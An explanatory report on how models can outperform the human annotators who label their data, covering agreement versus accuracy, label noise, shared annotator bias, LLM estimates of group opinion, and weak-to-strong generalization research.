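# Can a model judge better than its human annotators, and how should their disagreements be reviewed?

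## What does it mean for a model to judge better than its annotators?

Many computer models make judgements, such as whether a comment breaks a platform's rules, whether a scan shows a tumour, what mark an essay deserves, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Most of them learn to do this from people. A person whose judgements are used to train or score a model is an *annotator*, and the recorded answer for a case is its *reference label*. In most projects, the reference label is the answer that an annotator chose, or that most of several annotators chose.

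Scoring a model against its annotators' labels works while the model is worse than the annotators, but becomes unreliable once it catches up. The model loses a point wherever it is right and the annotator was wrong, so a developer who reads only the score cannot tell whether the model is worse or better than its annotators. Makers of medical tests have long had the same difficulty, because they often have to evaluate a new test against an older, cruder one.

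### How human labels train and score a model

A *classifier* sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as "breaks the rules" and "fine". Developers collect examples, pay annotators to label them, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. They hold back some labelled examples, run the finished model on those, and report the share of outputs that match the labels, which they usually call "accuracy".

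A *reward model* gives answers scores that developers use to train another model, such as a chatbot. Annotators see two answers to the same question and pick one, and developers train the reward model to score the chosen answer higher. In the usual version, a larger gap between the scores means a higher predicted probability that a person would pick the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so the annotators' preferences, and possibly their mistakes, reach the chatbot through the reward model. To test a reward model, developers count how often it gives the higher score to the answer people picked, using pairs it has not seen.

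A language model can also act as a judge without any training on labels for the task. A developer writes instructions, and the model reads an answer and returns a verdict. Human labels are usually used afterwards to check the judge. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, checked its judge on 300 answers that at least two annotators had each marked right or wrong, with a third person to break ties. It reports that the judge "achieves 92.67% accuracy", meaning that the judge matched the people's verdict that often. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI, the judge matched individual annotators on 86.7% of comparisons, and the annotators matched each other on 88.9%. This is fair evidence that the judge is about as consistent with the annotators as they are with one another, but it doesn't show how often the judge or the annotators were right.

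### Agreement and correctness

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) distinguish *oracle accuracy*, which is how often a judgement matches the true answer, from *agreement*, which is how often it matches the annotators' answer. The true answer may be impossible to observe, and they complain that many benchmarks treat agreement as if it were oracle accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) allows test makers to use terms of accuracy only when they compare a test with a "reference standard", the best available method of finding out whether the patient has the condition. A maker who compares a new test with anything less should report "percent agreement".

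A small calculation gives the size of the problem. Take yes/no cases, a model that is right with probability *m*, and labels that are right with probability *a*, and suppose that the model's mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes. The two agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give:

agreement = *ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)

With a model that is 95% accurate and labels that are 80% accurate, this comes to 0.76 + 0.01, or 77%. Out of 100 cases:

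| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 76 (agree) | 19 (disagree) |
| **Model wrong** | 4 (disagree) | 1 (agree) |

The model is right in 19 of the 23 disagreements, but all 23 lower its agreement score. A second model that copied the annotators exactly, mistakes included, would be 80% accurate and agree with them 100% of the time. Anyone who chose between the two models by agreement score would pick the much less accurate one.

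Agreement with the annotators is still useful for comparing models. With labels that are 80% accurate, the formula reduces to 0.2 + 0.6*m*, so each point of improvement in the model's true accuracy adds 0.6 of a point to its score, and a perfect model scores 80%. Among models whose mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, the more accurate one still scores higher, as long as the labels are right more than half the time. The ranking goes wrong when one model shares the annotators' mistakes and another does not.

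The formula above therefore depends heavily on the assumption of independence. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which concerns the automatic checking of answers, uses this assumption to convert a score against machine-made labels into an estimated score against human ones. The machine and human labels agreed on 97.5% of 3,212 samples, so the correction is small, and a score of 90% would become 88%. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) show what can happen when the assumption fails. Suppose the labels are 90% correct. A perfect classifier matches them 90% of the time. A second classifier repeats every wrong label and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of cases where the labels were right. It also matches the labels 90% of the time, but its true accuracy is 80%. Resnick and colleagues think it is generally unsafe to assume that a classifier's errors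 are unrelated to people's. The assumption looks weaker still for a model that learned from those same people, though how many of their mistakes it learns depends on whether the mistakes are random or consistently in one direction.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) produced the gap on purpose by adding errors to datasets and scoring models on both flawed and clean test labels. One method was to pick an annotator at random and restore all of that person's labels that had been overruled in the final dataset. When the errors were uniformly random, performance on the clean labels stayed high. With more realistic errors, the score on the flawed labels appeared to rise as errors increased, while the score on the clean labels fell steadily.

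Poor agreement is equally hard to interpret. A new test can agree poorly with the old one because it is better or because it is bad. According to the FDA guidance, "There is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation." Further evidence has to come from outside the comparison.

### Better at what?

So far, "correct" has meant "matches the true answer", which assumes that a true answer exists and that everyone means the same thing by it. In practice, a judgement can be right or wrong about at least five things.

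The simplest target is a fact, such as whether a tumour is present. A biopsy can usually settle that, but somebody still has to choose which method counts as settling it. The FDA notes that opinion and practice within the medical community determine which method is the best available.

A second kind of target is a later outcome, and human labels can be a very bad guide to it. Companies run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to different visitors and measure which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), experts who tried to predict the winner did about as well as chance, so a model that matched them perfectly would too. The experts were right 48.5% of the time overall and 49.3% of the time when they were confident, and a majority vote of 15 experts was right in 24 out of 50 cases.

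The target may also be a written rule, carefully applied. People can judge whether a rule is broken differently from how they judge the facts it depends on. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments, and collected 2,000 images or texts for each. Twenty people per item said which features were present (is this dog large?), and another twenty saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The rule forbade exactly those features, so the answers should have matched, but people found fewer violations when they were judging the rule, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments.

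The standard can also be an expert's considered view, such as a professor's mark for an essay that other students have also graded, or it can be the opinion of a population. How funny a joke is depends only on what people think of it, so an annotator with an unusual opinion isn't mistaken. The population has to be specified, though. Resnick and colleagues point out that labels from one group, such as workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, may not carry over to another.

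The same model can do well against one of these targets and poorly against another. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct rulings on the rule. The models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Their loss of accuracy was as large as if 20 to 40% of the training labels had been scrambled. But someone who believes that the listed features alone determine whether a code is violated would use the feature labels as the standard, and could then call the harsher model more accurate. The researchers suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a ruling might hurt someone, and do not regard this as an error.

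In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to professional judges and law students. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant looked and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way, and professional judges had done the opposite. The model therefore did better than the judges at following the rules, but worse if the standard is what experienced judges decide, and none of the reworded instructions Posner and Saran tried closed the gap. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner described a further experiment in a 2026 lecture, on which jurisdiction's law applies to a case. In that experiment,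 AI models applied the rules without mistake, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes erred. Posner was not sure that this is a virtue in a judge, and asked the audience whether they would want law students on the bench.

Even when the correct answer is agreed, people can disagree about which judge is better, because different mistakes have different consequences. Resnick and colleagues observe that a missed tumour harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see, but the hospital may face more legal trouble over one that 90% of radiologists would have caught. A model that finds more tumours overall but occasionally misses an obvious one could therefore be better for patients and worse for the hospital. Fairness also matters, since a model can be more accurate on average yet treat some group worse.

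### Better than whom?

A claim that a model beats "humans" can mean four different things. The weakest is that it beats one particular annotator, who may have been tired or badly chosen. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) warn in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a researcher could deliberately pick weak annotators to make a model look good.

The next standard is the average annotator, which Xu and colleagues define as the judgement one gets by picking an annotator at random for each case. They call a model "superhuman" if it beats this standard. That is a weaker claim than the word suggests, because several average people can be much better together than any one of them. If annotators are each 80% accurate on yes/no cases and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of seven 96.7%.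 The 95% model from the earlier example is far ahead of the average annotator, slightly ahead of a panel of five and behind a panel of seven. Resnick and colleagues measure a model by its *rater equivalence*, the smallest panel whose combined judgement outscores the model when both are scored against the labels of further raters. Larger panels help only when the members' mistakes differ, and the 15 experts on A/B tests gained nothing by voting.

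The majority vote is therefore harder to beat, and under some scoring methods it is impossible to beat. Calderon and colleagues propose a test that leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator match the rest. They prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, always giving the majority's answer earns the best possible score. Being right where the majority is wrong can therefore lower a model's score but never raise it. The test also sets a lower passing standard for the model because it is cheaper than an annotator, so a pass means that the model is a reasonable substitute for one. In their simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as the annotators passed at the most lenient setting they recommend.

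The highest standard for a model is the best expert, but researchers disagree about whether it is the right one. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the human score. Different people may have done best on different tasks, so the model may be held to a standard that no single person met. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) would instead compare models with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A model could do better than that sample but worse than the best experts, so readers need to know who it was compared with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what specific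 expertise they had.

### Four causes of a disagreement

Suppose a model flags a comment as abusive, but the reference label is "fine". There are four possible reasons for the disagreement, and the model's score drops by the same amount in each case.

When a model and an annotator disagree, the cause may be a *model error*, as when the model takes "my brother is an animal on the dance floor" for an insult. It may be an *annotator's slip*, as when the annotator presses the wrong key on a comment that calls a religious group vermin. It may be a *rule defect*. If a policy bans slurs but doesn't say whether people may quote one to report it, the model and the annotator can each apply a sensible reading and give different labels. Or it may be a *genuine dispute*, in which informed people still differ after careful thought, as they often do about offensive jokes. No single label is simply correct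 in a genuine dispute, so taking the majority's label hides the disagreement without settling it. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) observes that members of the group a comment targets often differ from the majority of annotators about whether it is offensive, and that they may have relevant experience the majority lacks.

Slips and rule defects are both mistakes in the standard, and this report calls them *reference errors* because "standard error" already means something else in statistics. The term includes faulty rules as well as wrong labels because an annotator who follows a bad rule perfectly will still produce labels that don't serve the rule's purpose, and a second annotator checking against the same rule will find nothing wrong.

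## How can a model make fewer mistakes than the labels it learned from?

A model can become more accurate than its labels because training removes much of their *random error*. Random errors, such as an annotator pressing the wrong key, vary from case to case and tend to cancel over many labels. Annotators can also have a *shared bias*, which makes them err in the same direction. If they all distrust comments written in slang, collecting more of their labels doesn't cancel the mistake, and the model may reproduce it more consistently than they did.

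### How random errors cancel

Suppose a thousand comments contain nearly the same insult, and the annotators correctly label 800 of them abusive but mislabel 200 as fine. If nothing in the text sets the 200 apart, a model that gives similar comments similar answers will match the most labels by calling all thousand abusive. It then makes no mistakes, while the annotators made 200. Training has in effect taken a majority vote across similar comments, rather than across several people labeling the same comment.

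A short derivation makes this exact for yes/no questions. Let *x* be everything the model sees about a case, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the true answer is yes. Suppose annotators record the opposite of the true answer with probability *r*, whatever the case. A recorded yes is then either a true yes that they left alone or a true no that they flipped:

P(label = 1 | *x*) = (1 − *r*)*p*(*x*) + *r*(1 − *p*(*x*)) = (1 − 2*r*)*p*(*x*) + *r*

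Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label = 1 | *x*) − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*p*(*x*) − ½)

If *r* is below one half, 1 − 2*r* is positive, so the label probability exceeds one half exactly when the true probability does. With 30% of labels flipped, a case that is 90% likely to be a yes gets a yes label 66% of the time, and a case that is 20% likely gets one 38% of the time. Neither probability crosses 50%. So the rule that best predicts the flawed labels also best predicts the true answers.

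The derivation describes what a model would learn from unlimited data. Flipped labels shrink the differences between cases, so a model needs more examples to detect them. At a flip rate of 30%, the differences are 40% of their original size, and for close cases the model needs about six times as many labels (1/0.4²). At a flip rate of 40%, it needs about 25 times as many. The model must also learn general patterns rather than memorise individual wrong labels, which a large network can do if it trains long enough. This is one reason developers test models on cases they kept out of training.

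Flips don't have to be independent of the case. The equation holds for each *x* separately, so annotators can make more mistakes on hard cases, provided that for a given *x* flips in both directions are equally likely and happen less than half the time. The argument fails for any recognisable kind of case that annotators usually get wrong.

The model also needs a correction when annotators make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose they miss 40% of abusive comments but wrongly flag only 5% of harmless ones. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that comment *x* is actually abusive, the chance that it is labeled "abusive" is 0.55*p*(*x*) + 0.05, which exceeds 50% only when *p*(*x*) is above about 82%. The model will therefore catch obvious abuse but miss borderline abuse. It will still rank the comments in the right order, so a developer who knew both error rates could fix the problem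 by lowering the threshold for flagging a comment from a predicted label probability of 50% to 32.5%.

### A network trained on mostly wrong labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a small neural network on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With correct training labels, the network misread 1.01% of the test images. When they changed each training label, with probability one half, to one of the other nine digits, the error rate rose only to 2.29%. When they made 80% of the labels wrong, the error rate was 8.23%. They corrupted the labels once, before training, so the network could not average the errors away by seeing the same image with different labels.

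The last result is possible because the correct label is still more than twice as common as any wrong one. Among images of a 7, for example, 20% are still labeled 7. The other 80% of the labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, so each gets just under 9%. If 90% of the labels were wrong, every digit would get 10% and the labels would carry no information. Guan and colleagues found that the network's error rate rose sharply only when the labels were extremely unreliable.

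They suggest comparing flawed and correct labels by *mutual information*, which measures how much a label narrows down the true digit. One correct label holds as much information as about 4.5 labels from the set that is 50% wrong, or about 52 from the set that is 80% wrong. So the 50,000 mostly wrong labels hold roughly as much information as 1,000 correct ones.

The result depends on how the errors are spread. If annotators had labelled 60% of the 7s as 1s, the network would have learned to call 7s 1s, even though fewer of the labels for 7s would have been wrong. Guan and colleagues write that a network's accuracy isn't limited by its teacher's, "provided the teacher's errors are random".

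Real annotators make many random errors. Guan and colleagues mainly studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who regraded a photograph repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. A fixed bias can't explain why a doctor changes a grade on the same photograph. The lower agreement between doctors suggests they also have steady personal habits, such as grading strictly. Those habits can also cancel out, if strict doctors balance lenient ones. The researchers got better results by training a network to predict each of 31 doctors' grades separately, and then learning how much weight to give each prediction, than by training it on the doctors' average opinion.

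### Formulas that predict better than the experts they copy

Psychologists had found the same effect decades earlier with much simpler models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from "least" to "most" psychotic, using only the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to match that person's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg then measured how well the psychologists and their formulas predicted those diagnoses.

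The average psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the average formula's correlated .31 (1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none). The difference is small but consistent, since 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the remaining, new patients, the formulas were still more accurate 72% of the time.

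Goldberg's explanation was that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they don't always rate identical profiles identically, whereas a formula does. But a formula also loses something, because an expert may notice a meaningful combination of scores that a weighted sum can't represent. An equation from earlier work on judgement separates the two effects:

expert's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

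formula's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

Here *R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula, *G* is how closely the expert's formula matches it, and *R*ₛ is how closely the expert's ratings follow the expert's own formula. *C* measures whether the expert's departures from that formula contain real information about the answer. With Goldberg's averages (*R*ₑ = .46, *G* = .68, *R*ₛ = .77, *C* = .08), the psychologists lost about .07 of accuracy by departing from their formulas and regained about .05 because some of the departures contained real information.

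The best linear formula for predicting the diagnoses themselves reached .46, far above the copies' .31. Most of the possible improvement therefore lay in weighting the scores better, which copying the psychologists could not do. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave .35, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove and still lost some of the experts' knowledge.

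In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) questioned whether such formulas succeed by capturing an expert's wisdom. He compared them with formulas that had random weights, but with each piece of information counting in the right direction, and with formulas that had equal weights. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

| What was predicted | Experts or students | Formula fitted to them | Random weights | Equal weights |
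|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later ratings by professors | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Artificial values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The fitted formulas beat the people every time, but random weights did about as well as the fitted formulas, and equal weights did better. This suggests that the experts helped by knowing which information mattered and in which direction, and that their particular weights added little. Dawes thinks people are good at picking out relevant information but bad at combining it.

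Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their formulas about 72%. Goldberg later reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial ratios, and 72% of the formulas then beat their officers. The result can therefore depend on how the input data are scaled.

Later reviews support the general finding, but the effects are modest. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that fitted formulas improve judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that in many studies the formulas' predictions were similar to the experts'. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgement tasks (249 in the version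 published in 2008). People's average accuracy was .55, against an estimated .64 for formulas fitted to their judgements. The paper calculated the .64 from the equation above instead of testing the formulas on new cases, so it may be somewhat optimistic.

The advantage was also larger for novices, averaging .11, than for experts, averaging only .01. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts use knowledge that a linear formula can't capture, and the experts' departures from their formulas did contain more real information than the novices'. A neural network can represent many of the combinations that a weighted sum leaves out, so it should lose less of what experts know, but it can also learn more of their shared mistakes.

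### Why shared bias survives

Goldberg's paper quotes a warning from 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of those judges will weight it wrongly too. Suppose, for example, that annotators mark essays out of 100 for the quality of the argument. Under the rules, they should ignore spelling conventions, but every annotator deducts 5 points for American spelling. Their marks also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the model can measure the quality of an argument perfectly from the text.

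During training, the model will learn that American-spelled essays get lower marks than equally good essays in British spelling. With 50 essays of each kind, its estimate of the deduction will typically be off by about 2 points, and with 5,000 of each, by about 0.2. The extra data averages out the random variation, so the model learns the deduction more exactly.

The trained model is nevertheless more accurate than any of its annotators. An annotator's typical error is about 11 points (√(5² + 10²)) on an American-spelled essay and 10 on a British-spelled one, while the model's is 5 on the first and close to zero on the second. But if an American-spelled essay and a British-spelled essay are equally good, random variation will lead an annotator to score the American-spelled one higher about 36% of the time, and the model will never do so. Higher average accuracy than the annotators is therefore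 no evidence that a model is free of their bias.

If only 30% of the annotators made the deduction, the model would learn the average, 1.5 points. But with yes/no labels, the model can avoid the minority's mistake entirely. If 30% of annotators wrongly fail a certain kind of essay and the rest pass it, most of the labels are still correct, and a model that gives the more likely answer will pass every essay of that kind.

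A developer could try to hide the feature by converting every essay to British spelling before the model reads it. The annotators' deductions would still be in the marks, but the model could no longer identify which essays had received them. If a fifth of the essays were originally in American spelling, the model would mark every essay 1 point too low, which wouldn't change their order. The shared bias would then act as random error in the model's training. Similarly, the writers' handwriting can't affect a model that reads typed copies of their essays.

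This works only if the model can't infer the feature from the rest of the text. American writers also tend to use American words, such as "sidewalk". Suppose that 80% of the essays with such words were originally in American spelling, but only 10% of the other essays were. The average deduction is 4 points in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so the model learns to take off 3.5 points for the vocabulary. Most of the bias has returned, and it now also affects British spellers who use American words. A model that can combine many such clues may recover nearly all of the original deduction.

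Studying the labels alone can't reveal the problem, because the marks would be the same whether annotators unfairly deduct 5 points from American-spelled essays or those essays really are 5 points worse. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty for image labels, where infinitely many combinations of true answers and annotator errors predict exactly the same data. Its method chooses the combination that makes the annotators as unreliable as the data allow. The paper proves that this can recover the truth, assuming that annotators err independently, that their errors don't depend on the image beyond its true category, and that correct labels outnumber each kind of mislabel on average. A bias against one recognisable group of cases breaks the second assumption, even if the annotators are right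 most of the time.

### When the target is a group's opinion

The same distinction applies when the target is what a group of people thinks. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked whether language models can estimate a group's average opinion better than human annotators can. They split the expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates into three parts:

error = bias² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V*/*k*

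*V* is the variance of a single estimate, and *γ* is the correlation between different annotators' errors on the same item. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows. With a bias of 5 points, a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.2, one annotator's expected squared error is 125. With ten annotators it falls to 53, and adding more can't bring it below 45.

The main experiment used 120 online comments. Separate groups of women, men and non-binary people in the United States said whether they personally found each comment toxic, and the share who did became the reference answer. Other people and several language models then estimated that share. The three GPT models in the main comparison each had a lower error than a single human estimator for all three groups, even when the human belonged to the group being estimated. People tended to underestimate how many others would find a comment toxic.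 Results varied widely between models, and some of the other models did worse than the human estimators.

A single model estimate of women's opinions was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. A model can match that average because so few answers give only a rough estimate of a group's opinion. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers will typically miss that figure by about 24 percentage points. The model is therefore useful when a project can afford only a few annotators per item. With enough randomly chosen members of the group, direct answers will be more accurate, because their average approaches the true share. Asking the same model repeatedly helps little, since it gives nearly the same answer each time.

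Training a model to follow instructions can make its estimates more consistent but also more biased. Amin and colleagues compared models trained only to predict text with versions further trained to follow instructions. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the further training cut the variance by a factor of about 33 but raised the average bias from about 1 percentage point to 10. The total error of a single estimate still fell, but most of the remaining error was bias, which repeated sampling can't remove.

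Reasoning step by step before answering sometimes made the estimates worse. For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, when 89% had. The model had judged whether the comment met a definition instead of estimating how people would react. The same shift could improve the estimates of models that had been overestimating toxicity.

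The models were weaker on groups that are probably rarer in their training data. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot replies, all 16 models tested made larger errors as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But narrower groups weren't always harder, since several models estimated the views of young men with little education better than those of young people in general.

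A model with a low average error can also fail to tell groups apart, because it could give nearly the same estimate for every group. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether estimates tracked how the differences between groups varied from comment to comment. People and the best models tracked the differences between women and men about equally well. For men and non-binary people, the estimates from people judging their own group had a correlation of .31 with the real differences. Several models scored below .08, and only GPT-5.1 with limited reasoning came close to the human figure. Anyone who needs to know where a minority's view differs from the majority's would have reason to ask members of that minority, even if a model's average error is lower.

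These models already had relevant knowledge from their earlier training, just as a student may start out knowing more than the supervisor. None of them had trained on the reference answers, so their advantage didn't come from averaging away those annotators' random errors.

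## How far can a strong model surpass a weaker supervisor?

When a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, it usually becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Across experiments, the gain ranged from almost nothing to enough to match a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels. Random errors cancelling out can explain at most part of the gain, because a weak model makes many of its mistakes consistently, on the kinds of cases that are hard for it. The strong model also has knowledge from its earlier training, and the weak labels may help mainly by indicating which task to apply it to.

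Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named this effect and started the field with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise future models whose work is too hard for people to check reliably, such as a million lines of complicated code. They couldn't test that directly, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future model.

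### Three models and one score

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a small pretrained model, the *weak supervisor*, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the *strong student*, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well the student could have done. That copy's score is the *ceiling*.

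The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

PGR can make a small gain look large when the supervisor is already close to the ceiling. One reward model in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) beat its supervisor by only 0.82 percentage points but had a PGR of about 10, because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor.

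PGR also counts what the student could already do without the weak labels as part of the gain from them. In Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), *Trust Functions*, the supervisor answered 52.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The largest student answered 79.4% correctly before any training on the task and 87.0% after training on correct labels, so the untrained student already had a PGR of 0.78. Training it on randomly chosen weak labels raised its accuracy to 86.0%, a PGR of 0.97. Measured from the untrained student's accuracy, however, that gain was 87% of the improvement from correct labels. *Trust Functions* reports this second measure, which it calls "recovery", so its figures aren't comparable with PGRs.

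### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 in many sizes, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tested three kinds of task: 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, ethics and common sense; chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move; and the comparisons of chatbot answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

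| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no language questions | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Training models of intermediate size in between |
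| Preferences between chatbot answers | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

The confidence reward had the largest effect. It is an extra term in the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though it slightly worsened smaller students' results. Another method used a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. This helped in chess, but it helped little on the language questions and not at all on the chatbot preferences.

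The weak result for chatbot preferences matters because reward models pass annotators' judgements on to chatbots. Burns and colleagues could not explain the result. The "correct" labels for this task were also people's choices, so even a PGR of 1 would only mean that the student matched a model trained directly on those choices.

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer in at least 10% of cases. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on the language questions,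 but finding that peak requires correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

There is some direct evidence that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read the correct answer from a large model's internal activations, and these were right 72% of the time on average. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels, despite their errors, made the correct answers easier to find in its activations, and new classifiers of the same kind were right 78% of the time. A model fully fine-tuned on correct labels was right 82% of the time.

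Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen in a simplified setting, a two-layer network. Each input has *d* dimensions, but pretraining has already narrowed the strong model's search for the feature it needs to a smaller space of *s* dimensions. The number of weakly labeled examples needed to find the feature within that space grows as *s*^1.5. If *s* is 100 and *d* is 10,000, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, compared with at least 10,000 for a learner without this pretraining (ignoring constants and logarithms). The guaranteed precision still depends on the weak model's errors, and the experiments used only synthetic data.

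### When disagreement measures the gain

A strong model can surpass its weaker supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which the amount of disagreement sets a minimum for how much the model improves on its supervisor.

Suppose that the labels are numbers, and let *D*(*a*, *b*) be the average squared difference between two functions' answers. Call the true function *f*, the supervisor's *w* and the student's *s*. The theorem assumes that:

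- the student learns whichever of its possible functions is closest to the supervisor's;
- the possible functions form a *convex* set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set;
- the true function is in the set.

It follows that

*D*(*s*, *f*) ≤ *D*(*w*, *f*) − *D*(*s*, *w*)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor, which Charikar and colleagues call the *misfit*. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

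The proof treats functions as points in space. The student's function is the point of the convex set nearest to the supervisor's. Imagine moving a fraction *t* of the way from *s* towards *f*. The squared distance from the supervisor becomes

*D*(*w*, *s*) + 2*t* × average[(*f* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)] + *t*²*D*(*s*, *f*)

The set is convex, so the new point is still in it and can't be closer to *w* than *s* is. For very small *t* the last term is negligible, so the average in the middle term can't be negative. Setting *t* to 1 then gives *D*(*w*, *f*) ≥ *D*(*w*, *s*) + *D*(*s*, *f*), which rearranges into the theorem. Geometrically, the angle at *s* is at least a right angle, so the squared length of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two.

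The student gains because it can't reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor marks essays with an error of 0.20, of which 0.05 comes from reacting to handwriting and 0.15 from reacting to spelling, and the two are unrelated. A student that reads typed copies learns only the reaction to spelling, so its error falls to 0.15. A student flexible enough to match every label would have no misfit, so the theorem would guarantee it no gain. In this theory, a "strong" model is one that represents the task well, which isn't necessarily the larger model. Charikar and colleagues found that a less flexible model could be the better student when data was scarce.

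The convexity assumption holds when developers train only a network's last linear layer, but generally not when they adjust the whole network. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of their result for finite data and a true function slightly outside the set, with extra error terms. The terms for finite data shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

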